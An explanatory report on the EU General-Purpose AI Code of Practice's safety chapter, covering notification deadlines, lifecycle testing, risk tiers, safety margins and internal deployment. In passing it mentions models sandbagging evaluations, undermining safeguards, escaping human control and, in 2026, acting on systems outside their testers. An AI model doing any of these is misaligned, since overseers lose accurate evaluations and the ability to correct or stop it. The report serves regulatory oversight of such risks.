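# Lifecycle risk assessment and capability forecasting in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

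## What the Code is and which developers it concerns

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that companies developing general-purpose AI models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published it on 10 July 2025. Any developer of a general-purpose model can use two of its three chapters, which cover transparency and copyright. The third, the Safety and Security chapter, is relevant only to the few companies whose models the Act classifies as having "systemic risk". Nearly everything below concerns that chapter.

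### The duties in the AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions apply in stages. Much of it governs AI systems, the finished products that people use, such as software that sorts job applications. A separate group of articles governs the models inside those products. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the company releases it. The large language models behind today's chatbots are obvious examples.

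Every company that develops a general-purpose AI model (a "provider" in the Act) must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), companies whose models carry systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate systemic risks, evaluate their models, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The duty to notify comes from Article 52 and the other four from Article 55.

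Article 55 requires a developer to test its model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also look for systemic risks and reduce them, track and report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The article is brief and does not specify which tests to run, how often, at what stage of development, or what result should stop a release, and the Code exists largely to provide that detail.

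These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

### Which models carry systemic risk

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) described systemic risks as risks specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, which can have a significant impact on the EU market. The concept is less economic than this wording suggests. The Commission's questions and answers describe systemic risks more plainly as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

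The European Commission's *Article 51* gives two ways a model can enter the category. The model may have "high impact capabilities", as measured by suitable tools and benchmarks. Or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises on the Act. Because capabilities are hard to measure, lawmakers chose to presume that a model has high impact capabilities once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion elementary arithmetic steps.

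The 10^25 threshold is a proxy, and the Act allows exceptions in both directions. A company whose model passes the threshold may send the Commission, with its notification, "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the arguments don't persuade the Commission, the model stays in the category. A model below the threshold can still qualify on its capabilities or by designation. The Commission may also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. It needs some such power because the category is meant for "the most advanced models", and a fixed threshold takes in more models as training runs grow. The consolidated text of July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

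Like the Act, the Safety and Security chapter attaches duties to models, so a company that builds a product on somebody else's model does not take on the chapter's commitments by doing so. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) still expects a signatory to consider, as far as it can reasonably foresee them, the software into which others may build its model and the computing resources available when the model runs, since both affect how dangerous the model is in practice. It also provides simpler ways for small and mid-sized companies to comply.

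### The notification clock

Under Article 52(1), a developer must notify the Commission without delay, and in any event within two weeks, after its model meets the condition for high impact capabilities "or it becomes known that it will be met". Notification can therefore be due before the model is finished. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the law as consolidated on 27 July 2026, keeps the original Act's two-week limit.

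The second half of that condition matters more. *Recital 112*, which gives the lawmakers' reasons for the procedure and is reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning and that companies allocate the computing resources in advance. A developer that has reserved enough computing for a run of more than 10^25 operations therefore knows before the run ends that its model will pass the threshold.

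The Code adds its own deadline to this legal one. A signatory must have confirmed its Framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risk, by four weeks after notifying the Commission or two weeks before placing the model on the market, whichever is earlier.

A company that decides on 1 March to do a training run it knows will pass the threshold must notify the Commission by 15 March. If it notifies on that last day, it must have a confirmed Framework four weeks later, by 12 April. If it planned to release the model on 20 April, the Framework would be due by 6 April instead, because it must also be confirmed two weeks before release. Few frontier models go from plan to release in seven weeks, so the four-week limit will usually set the deadline for a company's first model of this kind. The company then has to commit itself in writing while the model is still in training.

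One weakness is that the moment something "becomes known" depends on the developer's own plans, so a company that decides the size of a training run late would also have a later deadline.

### Who wrote the Code

Article 56 of the Act provides for codes of practice, and the AI Office is responsible for getting them written. *EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the AI Office as a centre of AI expertise within the Commission. The Office also supervises signatories under the Code. They send it their documents, and it checks whether they do what they have promised.

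The AI Office picked independent chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups on the Code instead of writing it itself. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it chose them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests, and sought a balance of gender and geography. Three of the groups produced the Safety and Security chapter. They were led by Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna; Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, with six vice-chairs.

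The opening consultation on the Code drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first and second drafts drew 354 and 336. The chairs also held workshops for AI companies and met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament. The final text followed a third draft and appeared about two months after the May 2025 target reported in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) attributes it to 13 independent experts, with input from over 1,000 stakeholders. The wording of the provisions examined here changed a good deal between drafts.

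The Code contains twelve commitments, one each in the transparency and copyright chapters and ten in the Safety and Security chapter. Each commitment has numbered measures, so "Measure 1.1(2)(c)" refers to a sub-point of the first measure under Commitment 1.

### What approval and signature change

On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, the Commission published an opinion on the Code. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that the Commission found the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, also judged the Code adequate. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* dates both findings to 1 August.

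The finding means that a developer may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but it does not make the Code law. At the time, Article 56(6) also allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act, a binding decision that would give the code general validity within the EU, as the European Commission explained in connection with a different code. The opinion of 1 August 2025 was not an implementing act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the paragraph and removed the option of approval by implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether codes cover the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes its conclusions.

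A company that has not signed the Code has no obligations under it, but must still meet all the duties in Article 55 and show the Commission by other adequate means that it does. A company can also sign only part of the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as having signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so xAI must show in its own way that it complies on transparency and copyright. The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than they would get by other routes.

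That certainty is limited. Under the Code's first objective, adherence does "not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A signatory that follows the Code has a strong argument that it is obeying the law, but the Commission can still disagree. The drafters also meant the Code to be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk, so a signatory that meets the letter of a measure but misses its point has a weak claim to be following the Code. How much pressure the AI Office can apply is disputed.

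### Four risks and two documents

A signatory must first work out which systemic risks its model poses. Part of this is open-ended. The company compiles a list of risks that could stem from the model, drawing on incident reports, on what it knows of similar models and on information from the AI Office, and then decides which of them are systemic. Four risks, however, are on every signatory's list from the start, because the authors of the Code specified them in an appendix:

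- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons or materials, or makes the attack more destructive;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including those that run critical infrastructure;
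- harmful manipulation, where someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

In all four cases, the concern is what a model could do or help someone do, so the rest of the chapter relies heavily on measuring capabilities.

Signatories record their work on these risks in two documents. The Safety and Security Framework (the Framework) covers the company as a whole. It describes when and how the company will test its models, how it decides that a risk is acceptable, what safeguards it will need as models become more dangerous, who inside the company is responsible, and whether governments or other outsiders have a say in its decisions to proceed. The company must give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days of confirming the Framework or any update to it. Once the company has placed a model on the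 market, it reviews the Framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the Framework is no longer suitable.

The Framework sets out the company's standing rules, and the Model Report describes how the company applied them to a single model. Before releasing the model, the company sends the AI Office the report, which covers the risks it identified, how it analysed and reduced them, what outside evaluators found, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It updates the report as the risks change. Signatories need to publish only summaries of the two documents, and only where publication is necessary to reduce systemic risk.

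The rest of this report covers two provisions on the contents and use of the Framework. Under Measure 1.2, a signatory runs quick tests on a model at points it has set in advance, from development onwards, and assesses the model more thoroughly when the results warrant it. Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), a signatory estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of its models has reached.

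## Assessing a model while it is being developed

Measure 1.2 applies throughout a model's lifecycle, so how early a company must begin testing depends on when the lifecycle starts. The Code does not define that starting point. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place it at the start of the large pre-training run, in which a model learns its general abilities from a large body of data. Smaller experimental runs beforehand do not count. Anything the company does to the model afterwards is part of the same lifecycle, including work after release and fine-tuning (further training, usually on narrower data, to specialise the model or change how it behaves). The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

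Giving a model a new name doesn't end a company's duties. If the company fine-tunes one pre-trained model into four successive releases, the Commission regards all four as stages of a single model, and the company must keep assessing that model throughout.

The quick tests under Measure 1.2 are called "lighter-touch" evaluations in the Code, and signatories run them at moments they set, called trigger points. Signatories must also take account of serious incidents, monitor the model's capabilities and effects once it is on the market, and adjust their safeguards to what they learn. An unreleased model has few users to monitor, so before release signatories depend mostly on the tests at trigger points.

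### Setting the trigger points

Samwald and colleagues give six examples of what a company may tie a trigger point to:

- time, such as a test every month whatever else has happened;
- training compute, such as a test each time the total number of operations doubles;
- development stage, such as the end of pre-training or of a round of fine-tuning;
- user access, such as a test before more people inside or outside the company can use the model;
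- inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it answers, which determines how long it can reason about a problem;
- affordances, meaning what the model can act on, such as a web browser or a machine on which it can run code.

A schedule of assessments based only on training compute would miss capability gains that require no further training. Giving a finished model a web browser, or letting it reason for an hour instead of a minute, can make it much more capable.

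Companies may use other measures, or only one of these. The trigger points must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and the company must describe and justify them in its Framework. The justification matters because little else limits the choice. If a company set a single trigger point at the end of pre-training, the AI Office could object that one was too few, but it could base that objection only on the company's own reasoning and the chapter's general purpose.

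METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives a fuller schedule in its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It suggests testing at each doubling of "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. It also suggests tests after each phase of post-training, and before new teams get access, the model gets new tools, or the company relies on the model for significant internal operations. METR leaves the justification blank for each company to write, and warns that the template may not fully adhere to the Code.

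Doublings are a natural unit because model performance tends to improve with proportional increases in compute, so going from 1 to 2 units matters about as much as going from 50 to 100. Companies can reasonably choose different intervals. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), Anthropic's policy at the time required full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

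### What a lighter-touch evaluation may leave out

The standards for a thorough evaluation in Appendix 3 apply to the full assessment, but a lighter-touch evaluation need not meet any of them.

Appendix 3 requires model evaluations to be scientifically rigorous. Their results must be accurate within the test, informative about how the model behaves outside it, and reproducible by other researchers. Testers must also draw out the model's capabilities, a process called elicitation, at least as fully as the relevant attackers could, for instance by fine-tuning the model or giving it better tools. They must reduce the chance that the model is "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming because it is being tested. If the company relies on safeguards to keep the risk acceptable, it must test those safeguards against people trying to defeat them.

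The testing team needs relevant expertise, which its members can show with a doctorate, a widely used evaluation method they developed, or three years' work in the field. It also needs deep access to the model, including where appropriate the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough computing power to repeat tests. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for testing most risks with most methods. Independent outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. If the company found nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

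At a trigger point, a company may run an automated set of questions on a saved copy of the partly trained model and record the score.

The obvious argument for lighter checks during development is the time that thorough ones would take. A company that spent 20 business days on each of four checks would need sixteen weeks, longer than some training runs, and most of the early checks would concern a model far weaker than the one it already sells. The principle of proportionality in the chapter's recitals also supports lighter checks, since the degree of scrutiny should match the risk at that point in the lifecycle.

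Low scores during development are weak evidence that the finished model will lack a capability. A model partway through pre-training has usually had none of the fine-tuning that makes it follow instructions, so a test without elicitation will tend to understate what the finished model can do. High scores are more informative, provided the test questions have not leaked into the training data. A careful company would allow for understated scores by setting a low threshold for concern, or by checking how its previous model scored at the same stage and what that model could do when finished, though Measure 1.2 requires neither.

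### From a test result to a full assessment

If a model's score on a set of hacking tasks jumps between two checks, Measure 1.2 requires the company to respond by "increasing the breadth and/or depth of assessment" or by carrying out the full assessment. It might add more hacking tests, assign skilled people to elicitation, or start the full assessment at once. No score makes the full assessment compulsory, and no rule requires the company to stop training while it investigates.

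That leaves the most important step, responding to a bad result, to the company's judgement. The Framework must describe the trigger points "and their usage", which arguably includes this response, but a vague description might be accepted. METR's template is more specific. At every trigger point, the developer determines which systemic risk tier the model has reached and then applies the safeguards for that tier.

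The full assessment has four steps:

1. The company identifies the systemic risks that could stem from the model.
2. It analyses each risk. It collects background information, evaluates the model to the Appendix 3 standard, models how the harm could come about, and estimates how probable and how severe it would be.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, chiefly by comparing the model with tiers it defined beforehand.
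4. If they are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

A provider can reuse the parts of earlier assessments of the same model that are still appropriate. For example, a literature review on biological weapons could serve for several rounds of assessment.

A signatory must carry out the full assessment before it places a model on the market. It must repeat the assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has materially weakened, and in most cases every six months for its most capable models. These repeat assessments accompany updates to the Model Report, which a signatory must provide only once it brings a model to market. The full assessment is therefore compulsory only once during development, just before release. Whether a signatory does one earlier depends on how it interprets its own quick tests.

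CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, interpreted the chapter similarly. It described the full process as applying to major deployment decisions, with light-touch evaluations, monitoring and incident tracking in between. But it considered the chapter's measures significantly more rigorous and comprehensive than best practice at the time.

The Commission's guidelines are worded slightly more broadly. They mention thorough measures "at regular intervals and before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model", and letting hundreds of employees use an unreleased model might well be a key decision. But the guidelines list these measures only as something that assessment "may involve", so a company that did its only full assessment before release would not clearly be in breach.

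### Keeping the Model Report current

Measure 7.6 governs what happens after release. A signatory must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds in some material respect. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions under which the company itself said its justification would fail has come about.
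- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more inference compute.
- People are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New evidence or better methods suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

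The last of these means a company may have to reassess a model it has not changed. If researchers find a better way to draw out a model's knowledge of chemistry, scores from the older method may no longer support the company's conclusion.

The company has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish an update after it learns of the grounds for one. But if the company itself causes the change, for example by giving a released model new tools that would materially alter the risk, it must complete the full assessment and the updated report before customers get the new version. In either case, it must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of the update being "confirmed". This means approved under the company's own procedures, so slower approval leads to a later deadline.

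Signatories must also send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, even if nothing has gone wrong. A signatory is exempt if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the signatory identified. The exemption for unchanged models covers only the six-monthly update, so an incident or a better test would still oblige the signatory to update the report.

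### Models no riskier than an earlier one

Companies release many models that are smaller or cheaper than their best one, and repeating every step for each would achieve little. Appendix 2 lets a signatory compare a new model with a "safe reference model" and skip some of the work if the new one is "similarly safe or safer". The comparison is made separately for each risk, so a new model might be similarly safe for biological weapons but still need the full assessment for cyber offence.

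A reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025, or have been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and have its Model Report with the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for the company's own models. The company may use another developer's model only if it has all the information it would need to assess that model itself, including the parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model). The company must also have no other reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

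The new model has to meet three conditions. The company must not foresee the new model causing the harm in a materially different way from the reference model. The new model's scores on state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks must all be at or below the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. There must also be no known difference, such as a new architecture or weaker safeguards, that could be expected to increase the risk materially. The company must build in a safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model.

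If a model qualifies for a given risk, the company need not engage independent outside evaluators for that risk before release or give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company also need not make the six-monthly updates or publish a summary of the Model Report. The company must still run its lighter-touch evaluations, assess the model before release and send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the comparison.

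METR's template goes further and has the company replace its own thorough evaluations with lighter ones that confirm the model "remains within established bounds". The explicit exemption in Appendix 3 covers only outside evaluators, so a company that followed METR here would have to rely on the general principle of proportionality.

The scheme has two weak points. First, models from before July 2025 can serve as references although nobody assessed them under the Code, so a company may be comparing a new model with one whose risks it never established to the Appendix 3 standard. This matters mainly for small models, because a new frontier model will outscore anything from that period. Second, the Code also lets a company disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk, and a model accepted on that basis can become the reference for the next one once its own assessment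 is complete. A long enough series of minor increases could add up to a large one. The company would have to notice this itself, or the AI Office would have to compare the reports over several years.

If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because an incident shows that it was more dangerous than the company thought, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

### The deadlines on a calendar

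A hypothetical company is training its first model above the legal threshold. The run will use 4×10^26 operations, forty times the threshold. The company has scheduled checks at 5×10^25 operations, at each doubling after that, after fine-tuning, and before more staff get access to the model. Its computers perform 5×10^24 operations a day, so the run lasts 80 days. The dates below are in 2027 and ignore public holidays.

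| Date | Operations so far | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | none | The company estimates the compute for the run and knows it will pass 10^25 |
| 25 January | none | Last day to notify the Commission; the company notifies |
| 1 February | none | Pre-training starts, and with it the model's lifecycle |
| 11 February | 5×10^25 | First check |
| 21 February | 1×10^26 | Second check |
| 22 February | just over 1×10^26 | Framework due, four weeks after notification |
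| 1 March | 1.4×10^26 | Last day to give the AI Office access to the Framework, if the company confirmed it on 22 February |
| 13 March | 2×10^26 | Third check |
| 22 April | 4×10^26 | Fourth check; pre-training ends |
| 26 April | | Access check; several hundred employees start using an early version |
| 17 May | | Fine-tuning ends; check; evaluations for the full assessment begin |
| 11 June | | Those evaluations have had 20 business days |
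| 15 June | | Release; Model Report due |
| 6 July | | Latest date for the Model Report if the company uses the 15-business-day delay |
| 15 December | | Six months after release; updated Model Report due unless an exception applies |

The 11 January estimate is required. The Commission's guidelines tell developers to estimate cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run starts, and to keep tracking the total during training if the estimate is below the threshold.

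In this example the first two checks come before the Framework is due, although the Framework is supposed to define them. By the time the AI Office can read the company's reasons for choosing these trigger points, the model may have passed two of them and completed about a third of its training. The gap affects newcomers, because a company with earlier models in this category would already have a Framework. It also depends on when the company notifies. If the company had notified on 11 January, the day of the estimate, the Framework would have been due on 8 February, before the first check. The two weeks for notification are only an outer limit, so 11 January is arguably the right notification date.

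The deadline of two weeks before release, 1 June here, has no effect, because the four-week deadline has long passed.

Checking at each doubling of compute also spaces the checks unevenly. The first three fall within 40 days of the start, but the next comes only after another 40 days of training, which use half of all the compute. If the model became dangerous in late March, the company might not find out until 22 April. An additional trigger every two weeks would fill this gap with checks on 27 March and 10 April. The compute schedule triggers no checks after 22 April, because the run has ended and the next doubling would be at 8×10^26 operations. From then on, the company relies on its checks for fine-tuning and staff access. If it had not chosen those, no check would be due until the full assessment.

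The search for outside evaluators also needs to start early. Samwald and colleagues give a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. For evaluators to start on 17 May, the call would have to open by 19 April, while the model was still in pre-training.

The Code lets a company submit its full Model Report up to three weeks after the public can start using the model, but only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must still send an interim report without delay, giving its detailed reasons for accepting the risks, the conditions under which those reasons would fail, an account of how it decided to proceed, and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The interim report may leave out the evaluation results and the outside evaluators' reports, so for up to three weeks the AI Office could have the company's argument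 for release without most of the evidence behind it.

### Development and use before release

In the example, several hundred employees use the model for seven weeks before the compulsory full assessment is complete. Measure 4.2 makes this harder to justify than the assessment schedule alone would suggest, because a signatory may proceed with "the development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" of a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The glossary defines use as use "by the Signatory or other actors", so this includes use by a company's own employees.

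Read literally, the Code lets a company continue training only if it has found the risks acceptable, months before the full assessment is due. That finding must take account of what the company learned from identifying and analysing the risks, the first two steps of the full assessment. The company must therefore do much of that assessment early, or decide on less evidence than Measure 4.1 seems to expect.

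Under the principle of proportionality, assessment can be lighter early in training, when the model is weak. A company that has assessed similar models can run quick tests and check whether they show anything the earlier assessments did not. This works less well for a newcomer, which has no earlier assessment to start from. It stops working for any company once its model becomes more capable than its predecessors during training, because the earlier assessments no longer describe the model and a new one is not yet compulsory.

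### Models that never leave the company

The legal position is much clearer for a model that a company intends to release than for one it keeps permanently for its own use, perhaps to write software or help design later models. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats these cases separately, because the duty to assess a model before release can apply even if the Act does not cover models that are never released. The distinction is hard to apply while a model is still in-house, since companies change their plans and internal use can last a long time. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. This period carries real risks, since in 2026 models under test acted on computer systems outside the companies testing them.

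The argument that the obligations do not cover models still in development starts from the wording of Article 2. The Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models the article mentions only placing on the market. Under Recital 97, the obligations should apply once a model is on the market. The definition in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. The chapter's glossary gives definitions in Article 3 priority over its own, so on the strictest reading a model in development is not a "model" for the purposes of the Code.

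That reading is too broad. It would leave the checks during training with nothing to apply to, and the duty to notify the Commission before training is complete would make little sense. The exclusion must be narrower, and the recital suggests that it covers only models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A model that handles a company's legal work or writes code for its commercial products has other purposes. Recital 97 does exempt models that a company uses for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that general-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject" to the relevant obligations.

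Pistillo finds the best argument for coverage in another sentence of the same recital, under which a model should count as being on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Companies usually connect a model to tools, data and software before using it, and the result is an AI system. On this argument, the duties begin when employees start using the system, whether or not customers ever do.

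Pistillo adds that, on the opposite view, the Act would perversely cover an in-house system built on a narrow, weak model, because putting a system into service is enough, but not one built on the company's most capable general-purpose model. He also considers reading "placing on the market" broadly enough to include supply within the developer's own business, but concedes that this would erase most of the difference between that term and "putting into service".

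The argument from Recital 97 has two weaknesses. First, a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override one, a principle Pistillo relies on when he rejects a broad research exemption suggested by Recital 109. The argument is therefore weaker if Recital 97 extends the meaning of "placing on the market" rather than explaining it. Article 3 defines the term by reference to supply on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity, and an in-house assistant does not fit that description easily. Second, the argument fails if a company lets only its staff in California use the model, because the company is then not putting a system into service for its own use in the Union. A separate rule covers AI systems whose output people use in the Union, but it does not mention general-purpose models.

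Even if the Act reaches internal use, a company might claim one of its research exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems with the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. This matters most for AI that helps to build better AI. Many researchers regard this as the most worrying internal use, and Samwald and colleagues list it among the capabilities that can give rise to systemic risk. On Pistillo's narrow reading of the exemption, the company would have to develop the model specifically for science and use it for nothing else, and Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. A company using its general-purpose model to speed up work on its next commercial one would find it hard to meet that test. However, the Act does not define scientific research, so a company could still argue that basic work on training methods qualifies.

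Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, reads this exemption as ending once a model is deployed, even internally. Experiments on a model would then be exempt, but a company's routine use of that model in its own work would not.

The Code partly fills the gap for signatories, who promise under Measure 4.2 not to use a model, even internally, unless they have found its risks acceptable. They must also describe in the Model Report how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But a company that never places the model on the market never reaches the deadline for a Model Report, so the AI Office might learn little about that use. California's Senate Bill 53 explicitly covers internal use and requires large frontier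 developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from it. Neither the AI Act nor the Code has an equally explicit rule, and Pistillo treats the question as open.

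## Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

Every assessment, however thorough, ends with the signatory judging whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Measure 4.1 governs how the signatory makes that judgement, and Measure 4.2 governs what it may do afterwards. The judgement depends mainly on systemic risk tiers, which are levels of increasing danger that the signatory sets out in its Framework.

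### What a tier must contain

The Code of Practice requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

A signatory must include capabilities in a tier's definition, but may add other measures, such as a model's tendency to deceive or an estimate of how much harm it could do. It could not, for instance, rely on a tier that begins once somebody has used the model in a successful attack on a power grid, because the model would reach that tier only after the damage was done. A company would normally place a model in a tier first and then ask whether its safeguards are good enough for that tier, because a safeguard such as a filter that blocks requests for hacking help does not remove the model's hacking ability.

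To make a tier measurable, a company has to turn a broad concern into something it can test. The cyber tier in METR's template describes a model that could carry out damaging attacks by itself, at or below the cost of hiring human experts. Under METR's test, a model reaches this tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The Code does not prescribe this or any other definition.

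A risk tier defined by a benchmark score is easier to test than one defined by the harm itself, but it covers less of the risk. METR warns that benchmark scores do not map clearly onto the capacity for real-world harm. A model that solves eight-hour challenges may still fail against a network that defenders are monitoring, and a model that cannot solve them may still help a skilled attacker work much faster.

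Biological weapons are harder to test for because nobody can ethically check whether a novice with a chatbot could kill a hundred people. METR's template instead compares a model with earlier ones. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each treated one of their models as possibly past a similar threshold. If another model scores similarly on biology benchmarks, METR presumes it has reached the tier too, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study with human volunteers, suggests otherwise. For harmful manipulation, the template lists possible safeguards but does not define the tier, so companies would have to write their own.

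The unreached tier keeps the scale useful as models improve. Once a model passes the top tier, the scale cannot distinguish it from a far more dangerous successor, and the company has no higher tier to forecast under Measure 1.1(2)(c). METR therefore notes that a company whose models have reached its biological tier needs another one above it, and suggests defining it as the ability to raise experts to the level of a leading state weapons programme. The Code does not specify how far above the current model the unreached tier should be, so a company could set it so high that no model would reach it for years, although the requirement that tiers be "appropriate" gives the AI Office grounds to object.

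### Risks without tiers

A signatory may use other acceptance criteria for a risk that tiers do not suit, unless it is one of the four specified risks. Appendix 1 includes risks to privacy, non-discrimination and the environment among those a signatory should consider. A more capable model does not necessarily discriminate more, and the harm depends heavily on how many people use the model and for what. A company might reasonably accept a discrimination risk as long as the difference in how its model treats two groups of job applicants stays below a set limit.

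Signatories must set tiers for the four specified risks. The Code doesn't explain why, but tiers measure capabilities, and those four risks depend on capabilities. Signatories have to estimate timelines only for risks that have tiers, so under this rule every signatory has to forecast all four.

Besides judging each risk separately, a signatory must decide whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. For example, if a model carried five independent risks, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be about 4.9%. A company that accepts a 1% chance might not accept that. Capability tiers cannot be combined this way, because an eight-hour hacking score and a biology benchmark score have no common unit. METR points out that the Code prescribes no method for judging the total. One option METR mentions is to cap the yearly probability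 of a specific outcome, such as damage to critical infrastructure.

### The safety margin

A risk can reach a tier and still be acceptable. The Framework must describe, at a high level, the safeguards the company would need at each tier. It must also explain how the company uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method ensures that risks are acceptable. The usual approach is to accept a model at a given tier only if the safeguards for that tier are in place and work.

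When it applies its criteria, the signatory must include a safety margin that takes account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

- the sources of the risk, since a model's capabilities may improve after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, since testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do, and similar assessments may have been wrong before;
- the safeguards, since people may get around them or switch them off, and a model might undermine them.

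The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but the Code gives no size or formula for it. In a hypothetical example of how a margin might work, a company measures cyber capability by how long an expert would need to do the hacking tasks that its model completes with a 50% success rate. Tier 1 starts at one hour, Tier 2 at eight and Tier 3 at forty. The company accepts a Tier 2 model only if at most 5% of attempts to get prohibited hacking help from it succeed.

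The company bases its margin on its own record. Better tools and prompts have raised its earlier models' scores by up to half in the six months after release, so it multiplies the measured score by 1.5. Outside testers have sometimes got scores 1.4 times as high as the company's, so it also multiplies by 1.4, giving 2.1 in total. For safeguards, it has seen the success rate of bypass attempts triple once users shared their methods, so it multiplies that rate by 3.

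| | Model A | Model B | Model B with stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured task length | 3 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| With the margin (× 2.1) | 6.3 hours | 8.4 hours | 8.4 hours |
| Tier | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Successful misuse attempts in testing | no limit at Tier 1 | 2% | 1.5% |
| With the margin (× 3) | | 6% | 4.5% |
| Decision | acceptable | not acceptable | acceptable |

The margin lowers the score at which the company must treat a model as Tier 2 from 8 hours to about 3.8. Without the margin, the company would have put Model B in Tier 1 and released it with no limit on successful misuse. It would also have approved the original safeguards, since 2% is under 5%.

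Multiplying the factors is only one method, and it assumes that the two errors in the capability score are independent and grow in proportion to the score. A company could instead add a fixed number of hours, or estimate the probability that the true score is above eight hours and refuse to proceed if that probability exceeds some limit. All three methods could satisfy Measure 4.1, but they could give different answers for the same model.

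### Proceeding, and acting early

Measure 4.2 begins by prohibiting signatories from developing, releasing or using a model unless they have found the risks acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises this as a commitment to make "go/no-go decisions" on that basis.

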